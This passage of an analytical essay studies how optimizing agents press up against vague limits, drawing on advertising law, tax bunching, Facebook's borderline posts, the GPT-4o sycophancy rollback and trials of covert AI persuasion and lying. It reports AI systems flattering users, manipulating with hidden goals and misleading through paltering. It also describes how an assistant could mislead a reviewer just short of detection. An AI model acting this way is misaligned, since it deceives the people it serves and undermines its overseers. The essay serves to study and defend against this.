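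These are old laboratory studies that measured belief rather than purchases. They give some support to Premise 1, because they suggest that an advertiser can create a false belief without writing a false sentence. They do not show that implication persuades people better than a plain, accurate claim.

### How many misled people are too many?

Consumer surveys come closest to measuring the legal grey zone. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers about something material. The Lanham Act requires that a misleading claim deceive, or be able to deceive, a substantial segment of potential buyers. Neither standard specifies a percentage, so judges have had to decide what each phrase means.

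In *Firestone*, a 1973 case about an advertisement for "the safe tire", the Sixth Circuit thought it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if 15% or even 10% of buyers had been misled. The Third Circuit accepted 15% under the Lanham Act in a 2002 dispute between makers of heartburn medicines. Courts also weigh the quality of the survey, the other evidence and what is at stake, so these figures are not fixed limits. The question of what percentage is enough does not arise under the EU directive, because its average-consumer test is expressly not statistical.

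Survey figures such as the 48% in the pizza case need careful interpretation. Researchers usually show some people the disputed advertisement and others a version without the disputed element, then subtract the second group's result from the first's. Suppose 25% of people who read the water company's implied claim of consensus think that nearly all the engineers favor the system, and 10% of those who read an accurate version think so. The net figure is 15%, because the 10% brought the idea with them, guessed or misread the question.

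Chance adds a wide margin of error to the survey results. With 150 people in each group, a net result of 15% is compatible with a true figure from about 7% to 23%. With 1,000 in each, the range is about 12% to 18%. If a court punished every advertisement with a measured net figure of at least 15%, an advertiser willing to accept a one-in-ten risk of punishment could mislead about 10% of readers under the small survey and about 13% under the large one. In the enforcement models, too, a bigger panel made verdicts more predictable and let the agent move closer to the line.

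The share of misled readers also doesn't measure how much judges disagree. Judges might all agree that an advertisement misled 20% of its readers and that 20% is too many, which would make the case clear even though four in five readers understood the advertisement correctly. They might also accept a survey showing that an advertisement misled 8% of its readers but disagree about whether 8% is too many. So the 10% to 15% range roughly indicates where some courts have placed a threshold, not how many people find a message borderline.

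A low threshold favors the audience. In the models, a rule triggered by objections from 10% of judges pushed the agent well back from the middle of the grey zone. A rule triggered when 10% or 15% of readers are misled has a similar effect, and it depends on what readers understood rather than on whether they would call the message manipulative. An optimizer can still mislead just under that share of readers, so with a 10% threshold, a campaign that reaches ten million people could mislead 9% of them, or 900,000, without triggering the rule.

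### Did advertisers switch from stating to implying?

If the argument about boundary pressure is right, advertisers will respond to penalties for explicit falsehoods by implying the same things instead. US law gives them an incentive to do this. Plaintiffs in Lanham Act cases need more proof for an implied falsehood than for an explicit one, and the FTC presumes that all express claims are material but only some implied ones. But there is little direct evidence that advertisers switch in this way.

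Many of the reported cases involve implied claims. The FTC found that advertisements for the painkiller Anacin conveyed that science had proved its superiority, although they mostly avoided the word "established". The makers of Listerine said that it would not prevent colds entirely, but promised fewer of them. These cases cannot show what the same advertisers would have written without the law. Implied claims may also be overrepresented in published decisions, because companies may withdraw literal falsehoods once someone complains, leaving fewer long disputes about them.

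The pizza case does not supply the missing evidence either. While it was on appeal, the Los Angeles Times' *Battle Over Pizza Puffery Could Reshape Ad Landscape* (2000) reported that advertising executives were nervous because a victory for Pizza Hut could expose slogans such as Burger King's "It just tastes better" to similar challenges. This shows that advertisers pay attention to where the line is, but the reversal later that year removed the threat before anyone could see how they would respond.

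A convincing study would compare advertisements from before and after a change in enforcement, using an industry that the change did not affect as a control. Coders would separate explicit claims from implied ones, and the study would also measure what readers believed. The ban would have worked if explicit falsehoods and readers' false beliefs both disappeared. If only the explicit falsehoods disappeared, the advertisers would have found the nearest unblocked strategy.

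Regulators expect evasion. According to the FTC's (1952) report of the Supreme Court's *Ruberoid* decision, the agency's orders may go beyond the exact practice a company used in the past and "close all roads to the prohibited goal," an approach lawyers call fencing in.

### Two attitudes to going close to the line

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi Ex Rel. Knox* (1930) contains the classic defense of a company deliberately doing the most it thinks the law will allow. Superior Oil sold gasoline at the wharves of Biloxi, Mississippi, to seafood packers, who took it by boat to shrimp fishermen in Louisiana. The company wanted the sales to count as interstate commerce so that it could escape Mississippi's gasoline tax. It therefore had the packers sign papers stating that the gasoline was bound for a destination in Louisiana and would remain the company's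 property until it arrived.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes saw that the company's only purpose was to avoid the tax, and he did not hold this against it. He wrote that where the law draws a line, "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. But the court decided where the line was, and Superior Oil lost. The packers already had the gasoline and could do what they liked with it, so the papers changed nothing. Holmes admitted that this was a matter of degree on which minds would differ, and two justices dissented.

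*Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1952) concerned a trucking company that had sent carbon bisulphide, a flammable liquid, through New York's Holland Tunnel three times. On the third trip the load exploded and injured about sixty people. A regulation required drivers to avoid tunnels and crowded roads "so far as practicable", and the company argued that this was too vague to support a criminal charge. The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that it is fair for someone who "deliberately goes perilously close" to forbidden conduct to bear the risk of crossing into it.

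The decision was milder than this phrase suggests, because prosecutors still had to prove that the company knew of a safer, commercially practicable route and chose the tunnel anyway, or that it willfully failed to look for one. Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented with two colleagues, thought that the regulation gave drivers no usable guidance, since any delivery to Brooklyn had to pass through crowded streets and use a tunnel, viaduct or bridge, and the rule favored no route over another.

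A system that chooses among scored drafts is in a weaker position than the trucking company. If it drafted a message that gave the full evidence, then sent one that implied a consensus because it scored higher, its logs contain the safer message it rejected. Jackson's objection would apply if every available message were doubtful, but that is rarely true of a report to a reviewer.

In 1965, the Supreme Court applied the *Boyce* principle to advertising. Colgate-Palmolive had tried to prove on television that its shaving cream, Rapid Shave, could soften sandpaper. Its commercial showed the cream being spread on what looked like sandpaper, which a razor immediately scraped clean. The surface was actually plexiglass covered with sand. Real sandpaper needed to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved, and on the screens of the time it would have looked like plain colored paper.

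The advertisers no longer disputed that they had misrepresented the soaking time. The remaining question was whether a hidden prop would be deceptive even if the cream worked exactly as shown. The majority held that it would be, because the commercial told viewers that they could trust their own eyes instead of the seller's word. Justice John Marshall Harlan disagreed. He argued that if viewers could repeat the result at home with real sandpaper, the picture on the screen did not mislead them about anything that mattered. In the water company example, the majority's view means that inventing a measured saving of £300,000 would be wrong even if the system later saved that much.

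The FTC's order prohibited props that viewers would mistake for proof in any "test, experiment or demonstration". Colgate-Palmolive could still film actors enjoying mashed potatoes as if they were ice cream, as long as it didn't invite viewers to check the ice cream's texture for themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted *Boyce* to explain that the remaining uncertainty was fair because advertisers who came as close to misrepresentation as the order permitted took the risk of violating it unintentionally. The order could cover all the advertisers' products because they had used the same trick in three commercials.

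Holmes and the later Court agree that it is lawful to stop just short of a violation. Their attitudes differ in practice when nobody knows exactly where the violation begins. Under *Boyce*, each step closer raises the chance of punishment, which made the random judge in the enforcement models effective. But the random judge was effective only when the penalty was large, and according to the *Ruberoid* report, FTC orders exist to prevent future violations, not to punish past ones. A company whose first violation leads only to an order to stop has little reason to stay well short of a violation before it receives one. Once it is under an order, further violations can bring severe penalties.

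A company unsure whether a planned commercial complies with an order could also ask the FTC for advice. This resembles the arrangement in which a system submits each borderline message for approval and loses nothing if the overseer refuses. The FTC's rules reduced the danger by protecting only those who had presented all the relevant facts accurately, and by letting the Commission withdraw its advice. Under such rules, the water company's assistant could not use an approval as a defense if it had left out the false alarms when asking for it.

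### Manipulation without a false claim

Website design can influence people without making them believe anything false. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle an FTC lawsuit over its Prime subscription service. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. Cancelling took at least six clicks over four pages with fifteen options, in a process that employees called "Iliad". The EU's AI Act also addresses this kind of influence by banning certain manipulative techniques.

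Shortly before the settlement, a federal judge ruled that Amazon broke a 2010 law on online subscriptions by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. The FTC won this point under a fairly precise rule about the order of these steps, so it did not need to show where persuasion turns into manipulation.

The settlement also bars Amazon from using a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping." The label is closer to pressure than trickery, since it makes declining a subscription feel like giving something up. Banning only that sentence would have left Amazon free to test thousands of others, so the settlement requires a "clear and conspicuous" way to decline, which is itself a vague standard.

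## How people, platforms and chatbots behave near a limit

Published advertising cases cover only the companies that somebody challenged. Tax records show more fully how close people go to a line, because they include everyone who files a return and the line is an exact amount of money. If taxpayers want the highest income that escapes a higher tax, unusually many should report incomes just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Economists call such a cluster bunching. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews studies that look for it at notches, where the whole tax bill jumps, and at kinks, where only the tax on further income goes up.

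### Incomes just below a tax threshold

In the late 2000s, each bracket of Pakistan's income tax had a single rate that applied to a person's entire income. A self-employed person whose income rose from 500,000 to 500,001 rupees owed another 12,500 rupees in tax. Someone who earned 510,000 rupees therefore took home less than someone who earned 500,000.

In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) used Pakistan's tax records to see how people reacted to tax notches. A later version of the study, in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, covers about four million returns for 2006 to 2009.

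To measure a cluster, the researchers estimated how incomes would have been distributed without the threshold. They counted taxpayers in bands of 500 rupees and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold. The excess is how many more people were just below the threshold than the curve predicts, and the missing mass is how many fewer were above it. Everyone who moved down must have come from above the threshold, so the researchers widened the excluded range until the two numbers matched.

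Suppose the curve predicts 100 people in each band, and the bands just below the threshold together contain 400 more people than predicted. The excess is then 4 times the predicted count for one band. In the bands just above the threshold, people would keep more money by earning less. If each of these bands contains 70 people instead of 100, then 70% of the people who would have gained by moving did not move. Assuming the same share of everyone else with a reason to move also stayed put, the excess would have been 400/0.3, or about 1,333 people, if all of them had moved.

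Pakistan's self-employed taxpayers clustered below every threshold. At the four that Waseem analyzed most closely, the excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the expected count. But 51% to 86% of those who should have left the costly income ranges just above the thresholds stayed there. Wage earners reacted less. Their excess was 0.3 to 0.8 times the expected count, and as many as 90% of those who should have left the costly ranges stayed. Because the thresholds were round numbers, which people like to report anyway, these estimates exclude everyone who reported an income in whole thousands.

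Large clusters can form even when taxpayers respond only weakly to tax in general, if crossing a threshold adds a lot to their tax bill all at once. For most thresholds, Waseem's estimates imply that letting self-employed people keep 10% more of each additional rupee would raise their incomes by only about 0.5% to 2.5%, even if nothing prevented them from adjusting.

A 2008 reform supports the view that the thresholds caused the clusters. It let wage earners choose a tax schedule without the jumps, and Kleven and Waseem found that the clusters at the old thresholds disappeared. The possible exception was a very small cluster at 500,000 rupees, where many wage earners also had to start filing their own returns. The new schedule instead had kinks, where the tax rate on additional income changes. These produced little or no clustering, although some taxed additional income at up to 60%.

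### People who stay where moving would pay

The taxpayers who remained in the costly ranges are an example of weak optimization. Premise 3 is that the agent searches well enough to find the best option that escapes punishment, but most of these taxpayers did not find a nearby legal option.

Some people in the costly ranges just above a threshold misunderstood the tax. Returns state both a person's income and the tax they calculated from it, so Waseem could check whether the two matched. They did not match for around 15% to 30% of people in the costly ranges, compared with about 5% to 10% of those just below a threshold. Kleven and Waseem found that people who had filed returns before and people with the highest incomes were less likely to be in a costly range. People in a costly range one year were more likely than others to be in one the next year, but almost all had left after three years.

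Other people aimed for a threshold and missed it. Pakistan taxed people more heavily if at least 50% of their income came from self-employment. Many reported a share below 50%, some of them much lower than they needed to. Others clustered at exactly 50%, where the higher tax applied. They may have entered the same amount for wages and self-employment, or they may have thought that 50% still qualified for the lower tax.

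Responses to tax thresholds also vary with cognitive ability. Bastani and Waldenström (2022), in *The Ability Gradient in Tax Responsiveness*, linked Swedish tax records to men's scores on cognitive tests taken for military service. The top tenth of scorers reacted twice as strongly to a large kink in the tax schedule as the average person and three times as strongly as the bottom tenth. High-scoring business owners shifted income from one category to another, and high-scoring wage earners changed how much they worked.

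These findings suggest that clustering grows with skill and practice, as Premise 3 requires. However, some people fail to respond even though they have found the best option. An employee on a fixed salary, for example, may know exactly which income would be best for her but have no way to get it. A language model that chooses among its own drafts doesn't face this constraint, and it gets far more practice in training than a person gets from three years of filing tax returns.

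### Companies that stop when cheating stops paying

Another chapter of Waseem's thesis examines a minimum tax on Pakistani companies. Most companies owed 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was greater. The two amounts were equal when profits were 1.43% of turnover. A company could reduce its tax by overstating its costs until its reported profits fell to that rate, but below it the company was taxed on turnover, so overstating costs further saved it nothing.

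Companies' reported profit rates clustered at the point where the two taxes were equal, and the cluster followed that point when the rules changed.

| Companies | Point where the taxes are equal | Excess, relative to the expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tax rate, 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 1.43% | 4.44 |
| Normal tax rate, 2008 (no minimum tax) | None | 0.02 |
| Normal tax rate, 2010 (turnover tax doubled) | 2.86% | 2.05 |
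| Reduced tax rate, 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 2.5% | 2.00 |

A turnover tax of half a percent gave these companies little reason to produce less, so very few can have changed how they did business. Waseem concludes that they mostly changed what they reported. If production stayed the same, the change in reported costs was 15% to 67% of taxable profits, depending on the group. Clusters were larger among small companies and retailers, which can hide income more easily.

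The companies stopped at 1.43% because going further would have gained them nothing, not because they feared punishment. An overseer could restrain an assistant in the same way, by giving it no further credit for influence above a certain level. But a cluster of acceptable numbers should not reassure her. In this case, the companies moved toward the line by adjusting their reports, so the figures that looked most ordinary under the old rules involved a lot of evasion.

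### Test statistics and company earnings

By convention, researchers call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The surplus made up 10% to 20% of the barely significant results.

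Results with p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 were rarer than results with higher p-values, so a chart of the results has two humps. Journals' preference for significant results would not produce this pattern by itself. If editors simply preferred lower p-values, results would become steadily rarer as their p-values rose. Brodeur and colleagues infer that researchers whose results fell somewhat short of significance tried other analyses and published the ones that reached it.

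The 5% threshold for statistical significance is exact, but the rules on how a researcher may reach it are vague. Correcting a faulty measurement is good practice and inventing data is fraud, but choosing control variables falls in between because several sets are often reasonable. If no real effect exists and a researcher tries ten independent analyses, at least one will be significant about 40% of the time. Picking that one to report is the same process as writing many drafts and sending the best. The researcher is at fault for selecting an analysis by its result, even though the analysis itself may be defensible.

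Brodeur and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply elsewhere. The three journals reject most submissions, and publishing in them is unusually good for a career. Researchers may send negative results to less prestigious journals, so the full set of published tests may be less distorted.

Companies seem to treat zero profit as a line as well. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They also found unusually few with small decreases in earnings and unusually many with small increases. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would have had a small loss adjusted their accounts to report a profit instead.

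Accounting researchers have disputed this interpretation. If managers were manipulating their accounts, companies with small profits should have unusually high discretionary accruals, the entries for unpaid income and expenses over which managers have some choice. A later study could not confirm that these entries were the main cause of the pattern, and cautioned against using the ratio of small profits to small losses as a measure of manipulation. A manager can also avoid a loss by cutting waste or finding another customer, which is what shareholders want, and the company then appears in the same cluster as one that adjusted its books.

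Economists also disagree about tax clusters, mainly about what their size means. The standard method assumes that incomes would be spread smoothly if the threshold did not exist. A large cluster at a kink might come from people who react strongly to tax, or from a large number of people who would have earned about that much anyway. The working paper *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity* argues that the size of a cluster cannot reveal how strongly incomes respond to tax. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to show that when people cannot adjust their incomes freely, conventional methods may underestimate the response and overstate the precision of the estimate. Neither objection casts much doubt on the existence of the Pakistani clusters, which moved or vanished when the thresholds did.

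### Facebook's borderline posts

Social media companies enforce vaguer limits. In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed that these limits create an incentive to approach them. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Zuckerberg (2018) wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line, people engage more with a post, on average, as it gets closer to being forbidden, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. The Daily Dot described this borderline content as posts that are close to prohibited but do not necessarily warrant removal.

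Zuckerberg illustrated the claim with a curve that rises steeply just before the line. The curve had no numbers on its axes, and he did not explain how Facebook measured a post's distance from the line or how many posts it studied. He said the pattern held for almost every category of content, and gave as examples suggestive photos that stop short of nudity and offensive posts that do not meet Facebook's definition of hate speech. Independent researchers cannot repeat Facebook's analysis from what he published.

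Even if the curve is accurate, it has several possible explanations. People may engage more with a post the more provocative it is, and the curve may end at the line only because Facebook removes everything beyond it. A stricter rule would then lower the highest engagement a permitted post can get. Or the ban itself may make nearby posts exciting, in which case a stricter rule would make milder posts more popular than before. Or the people who are best at attracting attention may choose to post near the line, and would get almost as much attention with something milder. Only the first explanation clearly matches Premise 1, that influence keeps rising as messages approach what is forbidden.

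Engagement also differs from influence, since an infuriating post may get thousands of comments without changing anyone's mind. And the curve describes how audiences react to borderline posts, not whether an unusually large number of posts cluster near the limit. Zuckerberg argued that people have an incentive to write borderline posts, but gave no figures on how many do.

Facebook responded by changing the incentive. Packt Hub reported that the company would update its news feed algorithm to demote borderline content. Zuckerberg said Facebook was training AI systems to detect such posts and show them to fewer people, starting with clickbait and misinformation. He wanted distribution to fall as posts approached the line, so that the most provocative permitted post would no longer be the most rewarding. He thought moving the line would not solve the problem, because people would still engage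 most with posts just inside it.

Demotion works like the random judge's expected penalty, which grew as messages became more manipulative. But it has to outweigh the extra engagement. If each viewer is twice as likely to engage with a borderline post as with a mild one, the mild post does better only if Facebook shows the borderline one to fewer than half as many people. Demotion should also be gradual, because starting it abruptly at some score creates a notch and gives people a reason to write posts that score just below it. Pakistan's wage earners stopped clustering when kinks replaced the notches, which suggests that a gradual reduction would attract fewer posts to any one point.

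### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI explained what happened in two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Others involved the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

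The new version did more than pay compliments. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the favorable results, which it later called the wrong decision.

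OpenAI completed the release on April 25. Two days later, to limit the damage quickly, it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the measured results are good.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. But the rule is vague in the same way as the ban on manipulation. Encouraging someone to act on a delusion clearly breaks it, while calling a mediocre business plan "promising" is borderline. The harms that OpenAI listed include clear violations, so the model went past the borderline cases. It did so because nothing in the release tests penalized it for clear violations. This resembles the models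 in which the penalty was too small and the agent ignored the ban.

The episode supports Premise 4, because the model was rewarded for pleasing the people who rated it. It also gives some support to Premise 2, because the testers' unease was the kind of hesitation that marks a borderline case, and OpenAI gave the model the benefit of the doubt. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once. Controlled training experiments that add user feedback and keep everything else the same can measure that effect better.

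### Looking for a cluster without a measured line

Nobody has produced a chart of GPT-4o's answers like the charts of Pakistani incomes, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A bunching study needs a quantity that researchers can measure precisely and a known threshold. Kleven and Waseem considered tax records crucial because surveys often measure income too inaccurately to reveal a cluster, even when the threshold is known exactly. Ratings of manipulation are less exact than income surveys, since even trained raters often score the same conversation differently.

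When a limit varies from one overseer to another, behavior can cluster just short of it without the cluster showing in the combined data. Suppose the water company's assistant writes to a thousand reviewers, each with her own exact limit on pressure, and these limits are spread out like the judges' verdicts in the enforcement models, with a midpoint of 6 and s = 0.5. If the assistant learns each reviewer's limit and stops just short of it, a chart of the thousand messages would show a smooth hump around 6 rather than a spike, with 80% of the messages between 4.9 and 7.1. An assistant that knew nothing about the limits could produce the same chart if the pressure in its messages happened to vary in the same way.

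Researchers could tell the two assistants apart by comparing each message with its own reader's limit. They could also move the limits and see whether the messages shift too. Changes in Pakistan's tax rules revealed the cause of the clusters there in the same way. Facebook could try this by applying a stricter rule to a random half of its pages, without demoting borderline posts in either half. Raters who did not know which rule applied would score the permitted posts. Removing the worst posts would lower the average score in the stricter half even if nobody changed how they wrote, so Facebook would have to look for an increase in the number of posts just inside the new limit.

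## Trials with human participants: are manipulative messages more persuasive?

Premise 1 is that influence keeps rising as messages approach clear manipulation. Facebook's curve plotted engagement, so it could not test this. Researchers can test it by giving an AI system the same goal under different restrictions, randomly assigning people to talk to one version, and counting how many in each group change their minds.

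### A goal with and without manipulative tactics

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, comes close to this design. Its nine studies covered three topics in each of the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented food supplements. They then either chatted with the language model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read information cards, before answering again.

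The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. In the first, Gemini had a covert goal and was told to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. In the second, it had the covert goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The third group read the cards, which also favored one side.

An opinion counted as strengthened if a participant who started out neutral or leaning toward the promoted view moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement. It counted as reversed if a participant who started out opposed to that view crossed the midpoint. The published counts give these percentages.

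| Opinion change | Cards | Covert goal only | Goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Participants also had chances to act. On policy, 34% of those who read cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% of those who talked to the model given only a goal and 40% of those who talked to the model given tactics. On finance, the corresponding shares who invested a real bonus were 52%, 60% and 62%. The other four measures of behavior, such as donating or paying for a supplement trial, did not differ reliably between the groups.

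Tactics did better than the goal alone in all six rows of the table, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two health rows and for strengthened opinions on finance, and not for any of the behaviors. The researchers conclude that using more manipulative tactics does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. A small benefit is still likely. The six rows cover different people, so if tactics made no difference, they would do better in all six only about once in 64 tries. With roughly 500 to 700 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more.

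The health results may have another cause. Participants rated the model without tactics as less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3) and less helpful. The researchers suggest that, on health, the model's safeguards kept it close to the information supplied. The instruction to use tactics may have made it better at conversation on this topic.

### How often the tactics appeared

A language model acting as judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user or on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal. The rate more than tripled, while the share of policy opinions that were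 strengthened rose by about 1 percentage point and the share that were reversed rose by about 3.

The count is least reliable in borderline cases. The judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples labeled by outside experts, but it agreed with human labelers only 57% of the time on a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who reviewed a small sample of these hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than expected by chance (an alpha of 0.15), and with laypeople slightly less than expected by chance (−0.05).

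The eight tactics also don't include favorable ordering, omission or anchoring. Both versions of the model argued for one side, so both could use these freely. Both also had hidden goals, so even the milder version would be manipulative under some definitions. The study therefore compares two degrees of covert steering and has no group that received open, honest advice from the model.

People were less likely to change their opinions in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people and institutions. No tactic was significantly associated with behavior. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the work,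 suggests that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harm, but that the mechanisms need more research and behavior in a laboratory may not predict behavior elsewhere.

A smaller trial also found little benefit from adding tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an assistant. When the assistant secretly promoted a harmful option, about 60% of financial decisions and 42% of emotional ones shifted to one. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics did not raise either figure. With a neutral assistant, the emotional figure was 13%, and the financial one was 28% or 36% (the paper gives both). But the neutral assistant was trying to help people find the best option, so the gap shows the effect of changing the assistant's goal,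 not whether honest arguments for the harmful option would have worked as well.

### More claims, true or false

If tactics add little, something else must make these systems persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

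| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

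The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It was prompted to persuade by providing information, and it wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The experiment changed length, speed and claims together, so it does not prove that claims alone made the difference. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so exaggerated language does not explain its lead.

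These results count against the simplest version of Premise 1, because supplying many relevant facts is not manipulative in itself. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Rewarding a system for persuasion therefore encourages it to add claims but does little to encourage checking them. The water company's trial provides only a handful of facts, and once the assistant has used them, it can add more claims only by stretching those facts or inventing new ones.

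When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters little for a reviewer who reads one message and decides the same day.

### What permission to lie adds

False claims help a system persuade when the truth does not support its case well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. When the standard GPT-4o model argued for the theory and was allowed to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and it raised belief by 4.6 points. Restricting it to the truth did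 not significantly weaken its arguments *against* conspiracies, which lowered belief by 12.9 points in one experiment and 11.0 in the other.

Part of the difference came from conversations in which the truthful model failed to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it had 64% of the effect of the model that could lie. The two experiments recruited their participants separately, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized one. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that a wider range of permitted messages can increase influence. It also suggests that boundary pressure depends on how strong the honest case is. If the pump system is clearly worth keeping, the assistant may gain almost nothing by deceiving the reviewer, but if the evidence is against keeping it, deception may be the only way to persuade them.

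Even when banned from making false statements, the model could mislead by selecting suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting true claims side by side so that they implied something false, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracies still rose by about 5 points under the truth instruction and by about 11 in the experiments that allowed lying.

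### Do people react against persuasion they notice?

Influence may peak before a message becomes manipulative if people resist manipulation they recognize. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested several forms of promotion on 2,012 frequent readers who were choosing an e-book. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored," so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

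| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, placed near the top | 22% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 27% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% |

Favorable ordering alone did little, while active persuasion more than doubled the share. Warning people in advance had no significant effect, although the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points. Openly labeled persuasion worked better than concealed persuasion, probably because the chatbot did not have to be subtle. If manipulation means hidden influence, the less manipulative chatbot was more influential. An overseer who punishes only persuasion that people notice would push a system toward the concealed version, which is weaker but still more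 effective than neutral descriptions.

Few people noticed any bias or hidden motive to react against. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 15% of those who talked to the subtle one reported any bias. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, 13% of people making financial decisions mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant had only a goal. When it also had a list of tactics, 29% did, but the assistant was no less effective.

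After the shopping task, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1 point in the search group. This backlash was real but small, and it was the same size among people who had been warned, so concealment may not have caused it. The average also includes people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less to resent.

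Correction had a stronger effect on conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the experiment with the standard model, belief fell 15 points, to about 3 points below where it had started. Some of the drop may have come from anger at being deceived rather than from the facts in the correction, and the experiment cannot separate the two. In both studies, the researchers told participants the truth. A reviewer who reads a misleading message usually has nobody to do that, and she may approve the project before she finds out.

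### Averages and individual readers

The DeepMind result counts against the idea that adding manipulative tactics to any message makes it much more persuasive. It doesn't refute the argument about boundary pressure, which requires only that, for a given reader, some borderline message works better than the best plainly legitimate one, and that the agent can find it.

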